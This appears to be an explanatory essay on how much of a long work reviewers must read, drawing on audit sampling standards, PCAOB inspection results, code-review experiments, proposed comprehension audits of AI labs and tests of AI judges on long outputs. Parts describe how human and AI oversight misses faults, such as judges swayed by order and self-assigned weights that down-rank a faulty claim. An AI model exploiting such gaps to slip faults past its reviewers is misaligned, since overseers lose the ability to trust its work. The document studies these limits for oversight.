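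Block selection means taking neighbouring items, as the official does by reading the first 30 pages. ISA 530 describes it as rarely suitable for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. Suppose one chapter of the water report relies on a bad source, so that pages 201 to 215 are all faulty. An official who reads 30 pages drawn singly at random has a 20% chance of missing all 15. An official who wants more context might instead divide the report into 30 blocks of ten pages and read three at random. The faulty pages lie in only two of the blocks, so the chance of missing them all rises to 81%, even though the official still reads 30 pages.

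### Giving larger items a larger chance

In practice, auditors who sample check all of the few items that matter most and sample the rest. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which some sampling risk isn't justified, such as one where an error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. An auditor of the water report would therefore check the $41 million figure and every other large cost.

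Auditors can also divide the remaining items into groups and sample each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. Items within a group vary less than items in the whole population, so a smaller total sample gives the same risk. ISA 530 gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The auditor may sample just those items, but the result applies only to that 90%. The auditor must deal with the other 10% separately or judge it too small to matter.

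Suppose the water report has 20 pages of cost tables and recommendations. The official could read all 20, plus ten random pages from the other 280. This would include any faulty page among the 20, but would miss a single faulty page elsewhere 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a simple random sample of 30 pages. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the official can guess where a serious fault would be.

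Monetary-unit sampling treats each dollar as a sampling unit. The auditor draws dollars at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected.

| Invoice | Amount | Position of its dollars | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600,000 | 1 to 600,000 | 100% |
| B | $250,000 | 600,001 to 850,000 | 100% |
| C | $100,000 | 850,001 to 950,000 | 40% |
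| D | $40,000 | 950,001 to 990,000 | 16% |
| E | $10,000 | 990,001 to 1,000,000 | 4% |

The auditor picks a random dollar among the first 250,000 and then takes every 250,000th dollar after it. If the first is dollar 180,000, the others are 430,000, 680,000 and 930,000, so the auditor checks invoices A, B and C. Suppose C was recorded at $100,000 but should have been $80,000. An invoice recorded at $100,000 had a 40% chance of selection, so the auditor divides the $20,000 error by 0.4 and projects an overstatement of $50,000.

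The method is good at finding overstated amounts but poor at finding understated ones, because an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount. The error in the water report is an understatement. Suppose the costs in the report add up to $400 million and the official checks every hundred-millionth dollar. The false figure of $41 million has a 41% chance of being selected, whereas the correct figure of $410 million would have been certain to be selected. A cost that the author left out of the report cannot be selected.

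Claims in a report that aren't costs would have to be weighted by something other than money. An inspector could weight each claim by how much the recommendation would change if it were false, or by how many later pages depend on it. In a codebase, an inspector could weight each function by how many other functions use it, how many customers' requests pass through it, or whether it handles passwords.

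None of these works as well as money. An overstated invoice can't be wrong by more than its full amount, so its weight limits the harm. A one-line change in a rarely used function has no such limit, since it could expose every customer's data. An accountant can also add up a ledger without checking any invoices, but an official has to understand much of the water report to know which claims its recommendation depends on. If the AI system that wrote the report supplies the weights, a claim it wrongly rates as minor will get a low weight, much like the understated $41 million. Such weights are still useful for directing effort, as long as every page keeps some chance of selection.

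### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

Auditors use the term nonsampling risk for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to which items they sampled. An auditor may test every transaction and still miss a serious error. One cause is using the wrong test. For example, asking customers to confirm recorded debts won't reveal unrecorded ones. Another is failing to recognize an error in a document the auditor has read.

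If a reader notices a fault on a faulty page with probability *d*, the formula for the chance of missing every fault becomes (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. For an official who notices half the faults, the chance of finding none of the three faulty pages in a random sample of 30 rises from 73% to 86%. Even after reading all 300 pages, this official would miss all three one time in eight, so no sample could give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

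The PCAOB tells auditors to look for omissions by sampling from a source other than the accounts. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor can start from payments the company made later. Similarly, the official could take a list of repair methods from an engineering handbook, look for each one in the water report, and find that the report omits relining the old pipes.

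Auditors' samples can also be small because other evidence supports them. An appendix to the American standard gives a rough model in which audit risk, the chance that a serious error survives everything, is a product of four risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling test risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts contain a serious error before any checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch such an error. Analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other tests, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, fail to catch it. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and sets these three risks at 100%, 50% and 30%, the test of the sample can have a miss rate of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%.

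That greatly changes how much the official must read. To find at least one of 15 faulty pages in the water report, the official needs to read 54 random pages for a 5% miss rate but only 21 for a 33% rate. However, multiplying the risks assumes they are independent. Suppose one AI system checks the report's facts and misses half the faults, while another compares its costs with other cities' and misses 30%. If they fail independently, 15% of faults get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, as much as 30% could get past both, and the official would need to read 33 pages instead of 21.

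### What inspectors find in real audits

The PCAOB inspects audits after auditors have signed them. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, which are based on inspections of parts of 780 audits.

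| Auditors | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected | 38% | 23% |

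Auditors of brokerage firms did worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

A deficiency means that the auditor lacked the evidence to call the accounts right, though they may still have been right. The inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, so the auditors' own rules don't allow anyone to project the 23% to all audits. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the industry, cautions in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

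Even so, the rates are high for a profession whose method depends on keeping nonsampling risk negligible. The law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) lists revenue, the evaluation of audit results, and journal entries as the most common areas of deficiency in 103 brokerage audits. The revenue deficiencies generally involved too little testing, for example of whether the revenue was accurate. Fieldguide, a vendor, claims that PCAOB findings about samples concern how auditors selected items and whether they relied on untested company checks, rather than arithmetic. Its summary gives no figures, but it fits the pattern in the brokerage audits. Auditors seem to go wrong more often in deciding what to test and what the results mean than in calculating how many items to draw.

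The sudden improvement in the Big Four's inspection results shows how little a calculation of sampling risk can settle. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that their combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The rate then fell to 20%, and then to 8%. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of random variation producing a drop like Ernst & Young's at 1 in 6,000, given 64 inspected audits per firm.

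So luck is an unlikely explanation, although that calculation assumes the inspected audits were chosen at random. The result could instead mean that the firms improved, that inspectors chose easier audits, or that the regulator became more lenient. The post favours the last explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The dates on the four inspection reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four reports had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but says that this is speculation about a confidential process.

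Other evidence is mixed. The improvement had begun before the upheaval. In March 2025 the PCAOB reported that the rate for all firms had fallen from 46% to 39% (it later put the lower figure at 38%). The rate for foreign firms in the global networks rose slightly in 2025, which is evidence against a general loosening but doesn't rule out favours for the largest American firms. A survey by an international group of audit regulators found that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022 (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*), but it covers different countries, so it is inconclusive too.

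Chance more plausibly explains the differences between the four firms. PwC's 9% was six deficient audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Deloitte's 5% and KPMG's 13% were about three and eight deficient audits. If two equally good firms had 11 deficient audits between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three to eight about one time in five.

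### Checking every transaction by software

Software can now scan all of a company's transactions, for example by matching each payment with an order and a delivery note. This removes sampling risk from whatever the software tests, though Fieldguide itself warns that "coverage isn't projection". Scanning everything doesn't remove nonsampling risk, since the three records can match even if the goods never arrived.

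Auditors who use such software still have to sample. Suppose it scans 10 million payments and flags 0.5% of them. That is 50,000 payments, more than a team can examine by hand. The team also has to look for errors the software missed among the other 9,950,000. If it checks 300 of those at random and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, so as many as 99,500 could still be bad. The scan makes the search for known kinds of error much more thorough, but auditors learn about other kinds only from the payments they examine themselves.

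### Auditing whether researchers understand AI-written work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of AI companies, in which independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a randomly sampled piece of AI-assisted research to explain it. The audits would test whether those people understand the work, not whether it is correct. Each sampled item is a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes.

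The auditors have a limited budget. They may choose a contribution because it is important or new, because they have not yet covered that part of the company, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it closely. They should also draw some at random to follow trends over time. While preparing, they may drop a contribution they chose for its risk if the records show that people were closely involved, but they must keep the randomly chosen ones, because dropping any of them would bias the results.

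The contributors get short notice and then answer questions in a meeting of around 90 minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry understands that fully. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and a single critical gap is enough for a fail.

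After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm the contributors have fixed the problem. An executive becomes responsible for meeting a deadline. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. An appeal doesn't lift the pause, and a team that fails to hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions. These consequences may also lead staff to read more carefully in the first place.

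The table of sample sizes comes from the formula for misses. It shows how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With a failure rate of 25%, for example, the chance that 17 audits miss every failure is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget that would expose a systematic loss of understanding. That seems right, but 17 passes in a row would be less reassuring than the 99% chance of catching a failure suggests, because the failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

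Lower failure rates take more audits to detect. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab's staff about 150. At the pilot's pace of two audits a week, 90 audits would take the same two auditors 45 weeks. To catch a 5% failure rate sooner, Bodkin and colleagues would use warning signs as well as random selection.

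The table's figures also depend on auditors recognizing every failure. If they recognize only half, 17 audits have a 90% chance of exposing a 25% failure rate, not 99%. In the pilot, two auditors would grade each meeting separately and aim to agree at least 90% of the time. High agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but the same fluent answer could still fool both auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective.

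They also state that the table assumes failures are independent, which is unlikely because people on the same team share deadlines and habits. But if the auditors draw every contribution at random from one complete list, the chance of missing every failure depends only on the share of the list that would fail, however the failures cluster. Clustering matters when the auditors take several contributions from the same team. They would be tempted to do this because they need time to learn each part of the company before they can ask good questions.

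Suppose a lab has 20 teams with 20 contributions each, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it. The failure rate is 25% if five teams understand none of their work, and 5% if there is only one such team.

| How the auditors choose | Chance of missing five bad teams | Chance of missing one bad team |
|---|---|---|
| 17 contributions at random from the full list | under 1% | 41% |
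| 4 contributions from each of 4 random teams | 28% | 80% |
| 1 contribution from each of 17 random teams | 0% | 15% |

Concentrating the audits on four teams makes them far less reliable than the table of sample sizes implies, while spreading them across all the teams makes them more reliable than it implies. With one audit for each of the 20 teams, the auditors would be certain to find even a single bad team, whereas the table calls for 90 audits to be 99% sure. Real teams won't divide so neatly into good and bad, but even if failures were scattered evenly, spreading the audits would do about as well as drawing from the full list. After finding a failure, the auditors could test the rest of that team's work, following the advice in IAASA's edition of ISA 530 to extend tests to everything that shares a common feature with the errors.

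## The view that everything must be read: what code review shows

In the strict tradition of code review, someone other than the author reads every line of a change before it becomes part of the program, because one wrong character can crash a program or let in an intruder. An auditor can tolerate some error because errors in accounts, unlike errors in code, matter roughly in proportion to their size.

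### Why one line can matter more than the average

In 2014 Apple removed a single duplicated line, "goto fail", from the code its devices used for secure connections. The surrounding code was fine, but the extra line made the program skip a check that a website was genuine, so an attacker could pose as someone's bank.

Suppose a program has 100,000 lines and one of them lets anyone log in without a password. A reader who estimates from a sample that over 99% of the lines are good will be right, but the program will still be unsafe. Attackers search for the weakest line rather than sampling at random, and they need to find it only once. The $41 million figure in the water report matters in the same way, because the city's decision depends on it however accurate the other 2,399 claims are.

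Reading all the code also means that a second person knows it. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites research by McIntosh and colleagues that linked review coverage to software quality. This is only a correlation, and teams that review everything are probably careful in other ways too.

However, most defects that reviewers find are less serious than "goto fail". Siy and colleagues, in research that Rahman and colleagues also cite, report that 75% of the defects found in code review make a program harder to maintain but don't make it fail. A long list of comments is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a single dangerous line.

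### How many faults full readers find

Michael Fagan of IBM described the software inspection, the classic form of full reading, in 1976. Each member of a small team first studies a design or a piece of code alone. The team then meets to go through it and record its faults, and the author corrects them. Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin, in *Sample-Driven Inspections*, call these phases preparation, meeting and fault correction.

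Present-day review is less formal. An author submits a proposed change, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request. Reviewers see the added and deleted lines, write comments beside them, and approve the change when they are satisfied. They work alone, at times that suit them. Bacchelli, in *Code review effectiveness*, cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% of developers spent two to eight hours a week on code review.

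Individual readers miss most faults even in formal inspections. Thelin and colleagues went through 30 sets of data from experiments and case studies, covering both code and requirements documents. On average, a reviewer had a 27% chance of finding a given fault.

Extra reviewers help, but less than this average suggests. If every fault were equally hard to find, five reviewers working independently would together miss 0.73⁵, or 21%, of the faults. If instead each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each of the easier half and a 4% chance of finding each of the harder half, the average would still be 27%, but the five would miss 42%, nearly all from the harder half.

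An experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that reviewers do better on small changes. There is less evidence about reading speed. Uwano and colleagues tracked reviewers' eyes and found that many read all the code before examining details. Those who rushed this first pass took longer to find the defects, and a later replication had a similar result. Reading everything quickly and then going back may be better than working through the lines once, at least for code that fits on a few screens.

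### Later files draw fewer comments

GitHub and most similar tools list the files in a change alphabetically, so reviewers see Controller.java before Model.java even when Model.java matters more. In more than half of the reviews that Baum and colleagues studied, the reviewer started with the file at the top. If reviewers' attention fades, they will read the last files least carefully.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, looked for this in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. People had commented on the code in only 26,685 of them, or 12%. The researchers ignored comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long exchange wouldn't make a file look thoroughly read.

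Later files drew fewer comments. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.20, and −0.15 when they counted only the code as first submitted. The pattern remained after they allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test. (Tests are files that check whether the rest of the program works. They attract less discussion and often come late in the alphabet.)

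Even with a correlation of −0.20, the first and last files in a long list can receive very different numbers of comments. A reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, estimates that each file receives about 16% fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many as the first, and the tenth gets a fifth as many. The estimate is rough because the model explains only 36% of the variation in comments.

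The same pattern appears in commercial software. For *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) collected 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. They analysed the 9,475 suitable reviews, all of which had at least two changed files and at least one comment. The correlation was −0.12, weaker than in the open-source projects. The average change touched 14.8 files, of which 1.7 received comments. Reviewers may have read the other files and found nothing wrong, or they may have skipped them.

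Bagirov and colleagues also found that listing the files with the most changed lines first brought the commented files only slightly nearer the top. However, the original reviewers had worked from an alphabetical list, which biased the comparison in favour of alphabetical order.

Fewer comments matter only if reviewers also miss more bugs. Rahman and colleagues tried to measure this with 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. For each file in a change, they looked at the next change that edited the same file. If that edit had a description such as "fix" or "crash", they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in the first position and 61.5% of files in the thirtieth.

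The difference is small, and the measure is crude. A later fix may repair a bug that was there long before the reviewed change, and a bug in a file that nobody touched again isn't counted. Files late in the alphabet may also differ in kind from early ones. An experiment can avoid these problems by moving the same fault from one position to another.

### An experiment with two planted defects

Fregnan and colleagues wrote a code change containing five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted a defect in two of them. They asked volunteers to review the change as they normally would, without telling them about the defects. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 completed it properly.

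One defect, the Corner Case, was in code that calculates discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. A reviewer had to compare the code with the documentation to notice this. The other defect, the Missing Break, was in code that calculates shipping costs. The programmer had left out the instruction that ends the case for the United Kingdom, a mistake many programmers recognize on sight. As a result, British customers also got the increase meant for unlisted countries and paid double.

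For 56 participants, the Corner Case was in the first file and the Missing Break in the last. For the other 50, the researchers switched the two files.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner Case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing Break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

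The effect on the Corner Case was statistically significant, but the effect on the Missing Break was not (*p* = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take more mental effort to find. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it, because even if position affected both defects equally, a gap at least this large between the two effects would occur by chance about one time in four.

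The result is easy to misquote because the researchers expressed it in odds. The odds of finding the Corner Case were 34 to 22 when it came first and 18 to 32 when it came last, which is 64% lower. Bacchelli, one of the researchers, inverted this in his slides to "175% more likely to find the bug", but that figure compares odds. Reviewers found the bug 61% of the time when it came first and 36% when it came last, so they were 69% more likely to find it when it came first.

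Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most still denied that file order had influenced them (73% for the Corner Case and 76% for the Missing Break). Total review time didn't predict whether someone found either defect.

The miss rate rose from 43% in the first file to 60% in the last. Shape of Code objects that position explains almost none of the variation in who found which defects. With the two defects combined, it explains about 3%. But a factor that explains this little of the variation can still make a large difference to the miss rate.

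The miss rate is already high in the first file. Everyone could see the whole change, which was only about 250 lines long, but 30 of the 106 participants found neither defect. Overall, participants missed 52% of the defects. Professional reviewers may do better on code they know, though they also review much longer changes.

Reading everything still found far more defects than reading an excerpt would have. A reviewer who read one of the five files at random and caught 57% of the defects in it would have an 11% chance (a fifth of 57%) of finding any given defect, compared with 48% for the participants.

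### Splitting a change into smaller parts

If attention fades over a long change, programmers could submit several short ones. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 professional developers and students. The participants reviewed about 100 changed lines in a version of Pac-Man. The lines combined two unrelated tasks, giving an enemy new behaviour and moving some shared code. Half of the participants received both tasks as one change, and the other half received them as two. The researchers had planted three defects.

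| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Other suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that splitting helps reviewers find defects, although with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A change of 100 lines may also be too short for reviewers' attention to fade much.

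The false alarms show how missing context can mislead a reader. One reviewer of the combined change complained that only one class, or component, of the program used a certain method, but other classes used it too, as the reviewer could have discovered by looking at them. Similarly, an official who reads only page 147 of the water report may object to an assumption that page 20 justifies.

The reviewers of the combined change read about 420 lines an hour and found fewer than half of the defects. Only one of the 28 participants found the third defect. One person reading the whole work would miss a defect like that about 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a perfect reader who sees a random tenth of it.

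Rahman and colleagues found that very small changes aren't necessarily the safest. By their measure, reviewers missed bugs in over 60% of files in changes of two or three files, 35% in changes of ten files, and about 59% in changes of more than 20. They suggest that reviewers of small changes may lack context, while reviewers of large ones run out of attention. But small changes may also include many hurried repairs to troublesome files, which would need more fixes later however good the review. These data are too weak to support a rule that changes should have ten files.

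### Sampling to decide what to read in full

When there isn't time to inspect everything, a team can use a sample to decide which documents to read in full. Thelin and colleagues call this sample-driven inspection. A reviewer first reads part of each document, counts the faults, and divides the count by the share read to estimate the document's total. The team then spends its remaining time on the documents with the highest estimates.

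In their example, a manager has five design documents of about ten pages each. A reviewer reads two pages of each, or 20%, and counts only severe faults.

| Document | Actual severe faults (unknown to the manager) | Found in the 20% sample | Estimated total | Read in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| B | 15 | 1 | 5 | No |
| C | 10 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

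Reading the samples takes as much effort as reading one whole document, and reading the remaining 80% of A and C takes as much as reading another 1.6 documents. The total is 2.6 of the five documents, or 52% of the effort of reading everything. The samples contain about 11 of the 55 faults, and the rest of A and C contains another 24. The reviewers therefore read the pages that contain 35 faults, or 64%, even though the sample wrongly ranked C above B. If the manager had picked two documents at random after the sampling, those pages would have contained 52% of the faults on average.

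The 64% is the share of faults "exposed", meaning on pages somebody read. At the average detection rate of 27%, a single reviewer would find only nine or ten of the 55 faults. The method helps a team choose which pages to read, but it doesn't make anyone better at noticing faults.

Thelin and colleagues tested the method in a computer simulation of ten documents containing 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 faults. They allowed enough effort to read 5.5 of the documents. Choosing documents at random exposed 55% of the faults. With a 20% sample and reviewers of mixed ability, sample-driven inspection typically exposed 68%. When they clustered the faults within documents, which made the samples less representative, the figure fell to 63%. They recommend having one reviewer sample 20% to 30% of each document.

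These gains depend on the assumption that the worst simulated document had ten times as many faults as the best. This favours the method, because if all the documents were equally bad, it wouldn't matter which ones the team chose. The researchers acknowledge that they also invented the clustering patterns.

In *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness*, Runeson and Thelin (2003) later used data from real inspections of requirements documents, which describe what software should do. They tried several ways of drawing the samples and dividing up the documents. Their method beat random selection in most cases, even though the faults were fairly evenly distributed. This is better evidence than the simulation, but they applied the method to existing inspection data, and no team relied on it under a deadline. In *Applying sampling to improve software inspections*,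 Thelin, Ahrefors and colleagues (2004) also used industrial data to check the simulation model.

Sample-driven inspection is a compromise between the auditor's view and the reviewer's, and it suits a work whose parts differ in quality. The official could check one page from each chapter of the water report, then spend the remaining time on the chapter whose page had the most errors. This would probably expose a chapter built on a bad source. It would do little to find a single false figure in an otherwise careful chapter, because that chapter would score well and the official would read no more of it. In the example, about 20 of the 55 severe faults are on pages that nobody reads.

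### How people review AI-written code

AI systems have increased the time it takes to read everything. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted 6,260 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. At the Pac-Man reviewers' speed of 420 lines an hour, reading one contributor's work would have taken 15 hours a quarter in 2024 and would take 42 now. A colleague could still manage that, at just over three hours a week, but the Pac-Man reviewers missed most of the defects at that speed.

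The monthly figures separate changes with detectable AI use from other changes, and treat the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in any one quarter as a third group. Bodkin and colleagues assume these accounts use automation but didn't check whether AI wrote their code.

| Type of change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Changed lines per human comment, early 2024 | Lines per comment, June 2026 |
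|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | about 250 | about 550 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | about 690 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 450–740 | about 1,250 |

(The last two columns cover only changes that received a human review.)

Reviewers don't seem to treat AI-written changes very differently. Projects that merge many changes dominate the percentages in the table. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of core contributors, about 78% of changes received a review in June 2026, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. The groups also overlap, because many ways of using AI leave no trace.

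The high-volume accounts are more worrying. Their share of merged changes rose from 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, while their review rate fell by more than half. Across all three groups, the share of merged changes with no human review rose from about 24% to 32%. But more projects entered the data over time. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, the unreviewed share was about 24% in early 2024 and 22% in June 2026, so the overall increase comes from projects that became active later.

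A reviewer can approve a change without commenting, so a recorded review doesn't mean that someone read every line. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had at least one human comment on a specific line. Comments per line fell nearly as much in the 332 established projects, so newer projects don't explain the decline.

AI has also made tests a weaker check on code. Programmers often trust a change because it passes its tests, but Wang and colleagues point out that AI tools now commonly write the tests along with the code. The tests are then no longer independent evidence, and a reviewer has to check whether they test the right thing. Reviewers already tended to neglect tests. Bacchelli reports that test files were about half as likely as other files to be discussed. In a related experiment, reviewers who saw the test file first were much more likely to find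 the bug in it, and just as likely to find the bugs in the main code.

Reviewers may also be losing practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. If the same happens to people who work with AI every day, they will find fewer faults per hour just as they have more code to read. The experiments only covered people learning something new, so experienced reviewers may be less affected.

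### What review counts can show about missed faults

Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews and comments, not faults, so their data can't show whether reviewers now miss more. Comments per line could have halved because reviewers read less carefully, but also because the code has fewer faults, automated checks catch problems before a person looks, or more of the lines are routine. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures aren't evidence of good understanding and that changes in them don't prove poor understanding.

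Rahman and colleagues give another reason not to treat comments as a measure of safety. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after allowing for the size of the change, probably because reviewers comment more on difficult code, which also has more bugs left after the review. Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file in a change lowers the odds that a given file gets a comment by 8.7%, so the odds are about a fifth as high in a change of 20 files as in a change of two. Some of that fall is automatic, since a reviewer who makes one comment per change leaves more files without a comment when the change has more files.

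Estimating a review's miss rate requires another way to find faults. A company could plant faults in real changes, as Fregnan and colleagues did in theirs, and remove them before release. It could also trace later failures to the changes that caused them and record how much human attention each change had received. Chan and colleagues propose this for AI companies, according to Bodkin and colleagues. But such records come late and omit faults that haven't yet caused trouble.

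A third method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another, working separately, finds 10, including 4 that the first also found. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain.

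This simple estimate is too low when some faults are much harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Statisticians have versions that allow for differences in difficulty, but they still have to infer the number of hard faults from the faults reviewers found. In the Pac-Man experiment, 27 of the 28 participants overlooked the third defect. Any two of those 27 could have found the same other defects and concluded that none remained.

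## The view that AI systems should read everything and show people the passages that matter

The official has time to check 30 pages of the water report, but an AI system can read all 300 in minutes. Some researchers conclude that AI should read the whole document and people should spend their time on the passages it selects.

Suppose ten of the 300 pages contain a serious fault. On average, 30 random pages include one of them. If an AI system flags 30 pages, including eight of the faulty ones, an official who checks the flagged pages will see eight faults in the same five hours. Software can also compare distant pages, such as pages 40 and 260, which give conflicting counts of homes. A random sample of 30 pages includes both only 1% of the time.

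But the official now depends on the AI system's selection. Two faulty pages remain among the 270 that the system didn't flag, and the official has no indication that they should look there. How much this matters depends on the system's miss rate and on how the official uses its output. The system might score the whole report, list suspected faults for the official to check, or argue against another system, with each choosing passages for the official to read.

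### AI judges that score the whole work

Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a test whose outputs average about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 14 pages of the water report. The AI judges rate research reports, rank scientific surveys, choose the better of two pieces of creative writing, compare the insight of medical reviews, and decide whether a long chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Chen and colleagues compare these verdicts with those of human experts.

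They tested seven models, one of them with its reasoning mode both on and off. Each judged the outputs unaided, with a scoring guide, with reference material such as an expert's answer, and with both. The best combination of model and aids agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average combination 56.4%. Guessing which of two works is better would score about 50%. If every task were a comparison without ties, 67.4% would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.35.

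Agreement was highest where the judge had something definite to check. On the chains of reasoning, giving the judge a reference answer raised average agreement from 55% to 82%. On research reports in their original Word format, the task most like judging the water report, agreement averaged only 45%. This doesn't mean the judges did worse than chance, because the benchmark also counts as errors wrongly declared ties and runs in which the text was too long for the model or the model refused to judge it. Longer outputs lowered agreement in only three of the six datasets, so length is only part of the difficulty.

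Some of the judges' errors would worry an editor. One question was about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another long answer described a different technology from the one in the question, and the same judge scored it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Judges also favoured works because of the order in which they appeared. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice 56% of the time.

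Newer models are probably better judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, with source texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time, or 83% with reasoning, while the best small models built for such decisions reached 71%. The source texts were long, but the answers may not have been, and only 17 of the 243 items were in the longest group. The water report would be about 200,000 tokens, roughly three times the longest source text in the test.

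### Reading a long text in pieces

An AI judge may process every page without examining each one closely. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu gave AI judges the same translations in segments of about 100 tokens, documents of about 500, and bundles of five documents. The judges flagged fewer errors in longer texts, whereas a judge that took equal care throughout would flag the same errors each time. Several judges also became worse at ranking translation systems.

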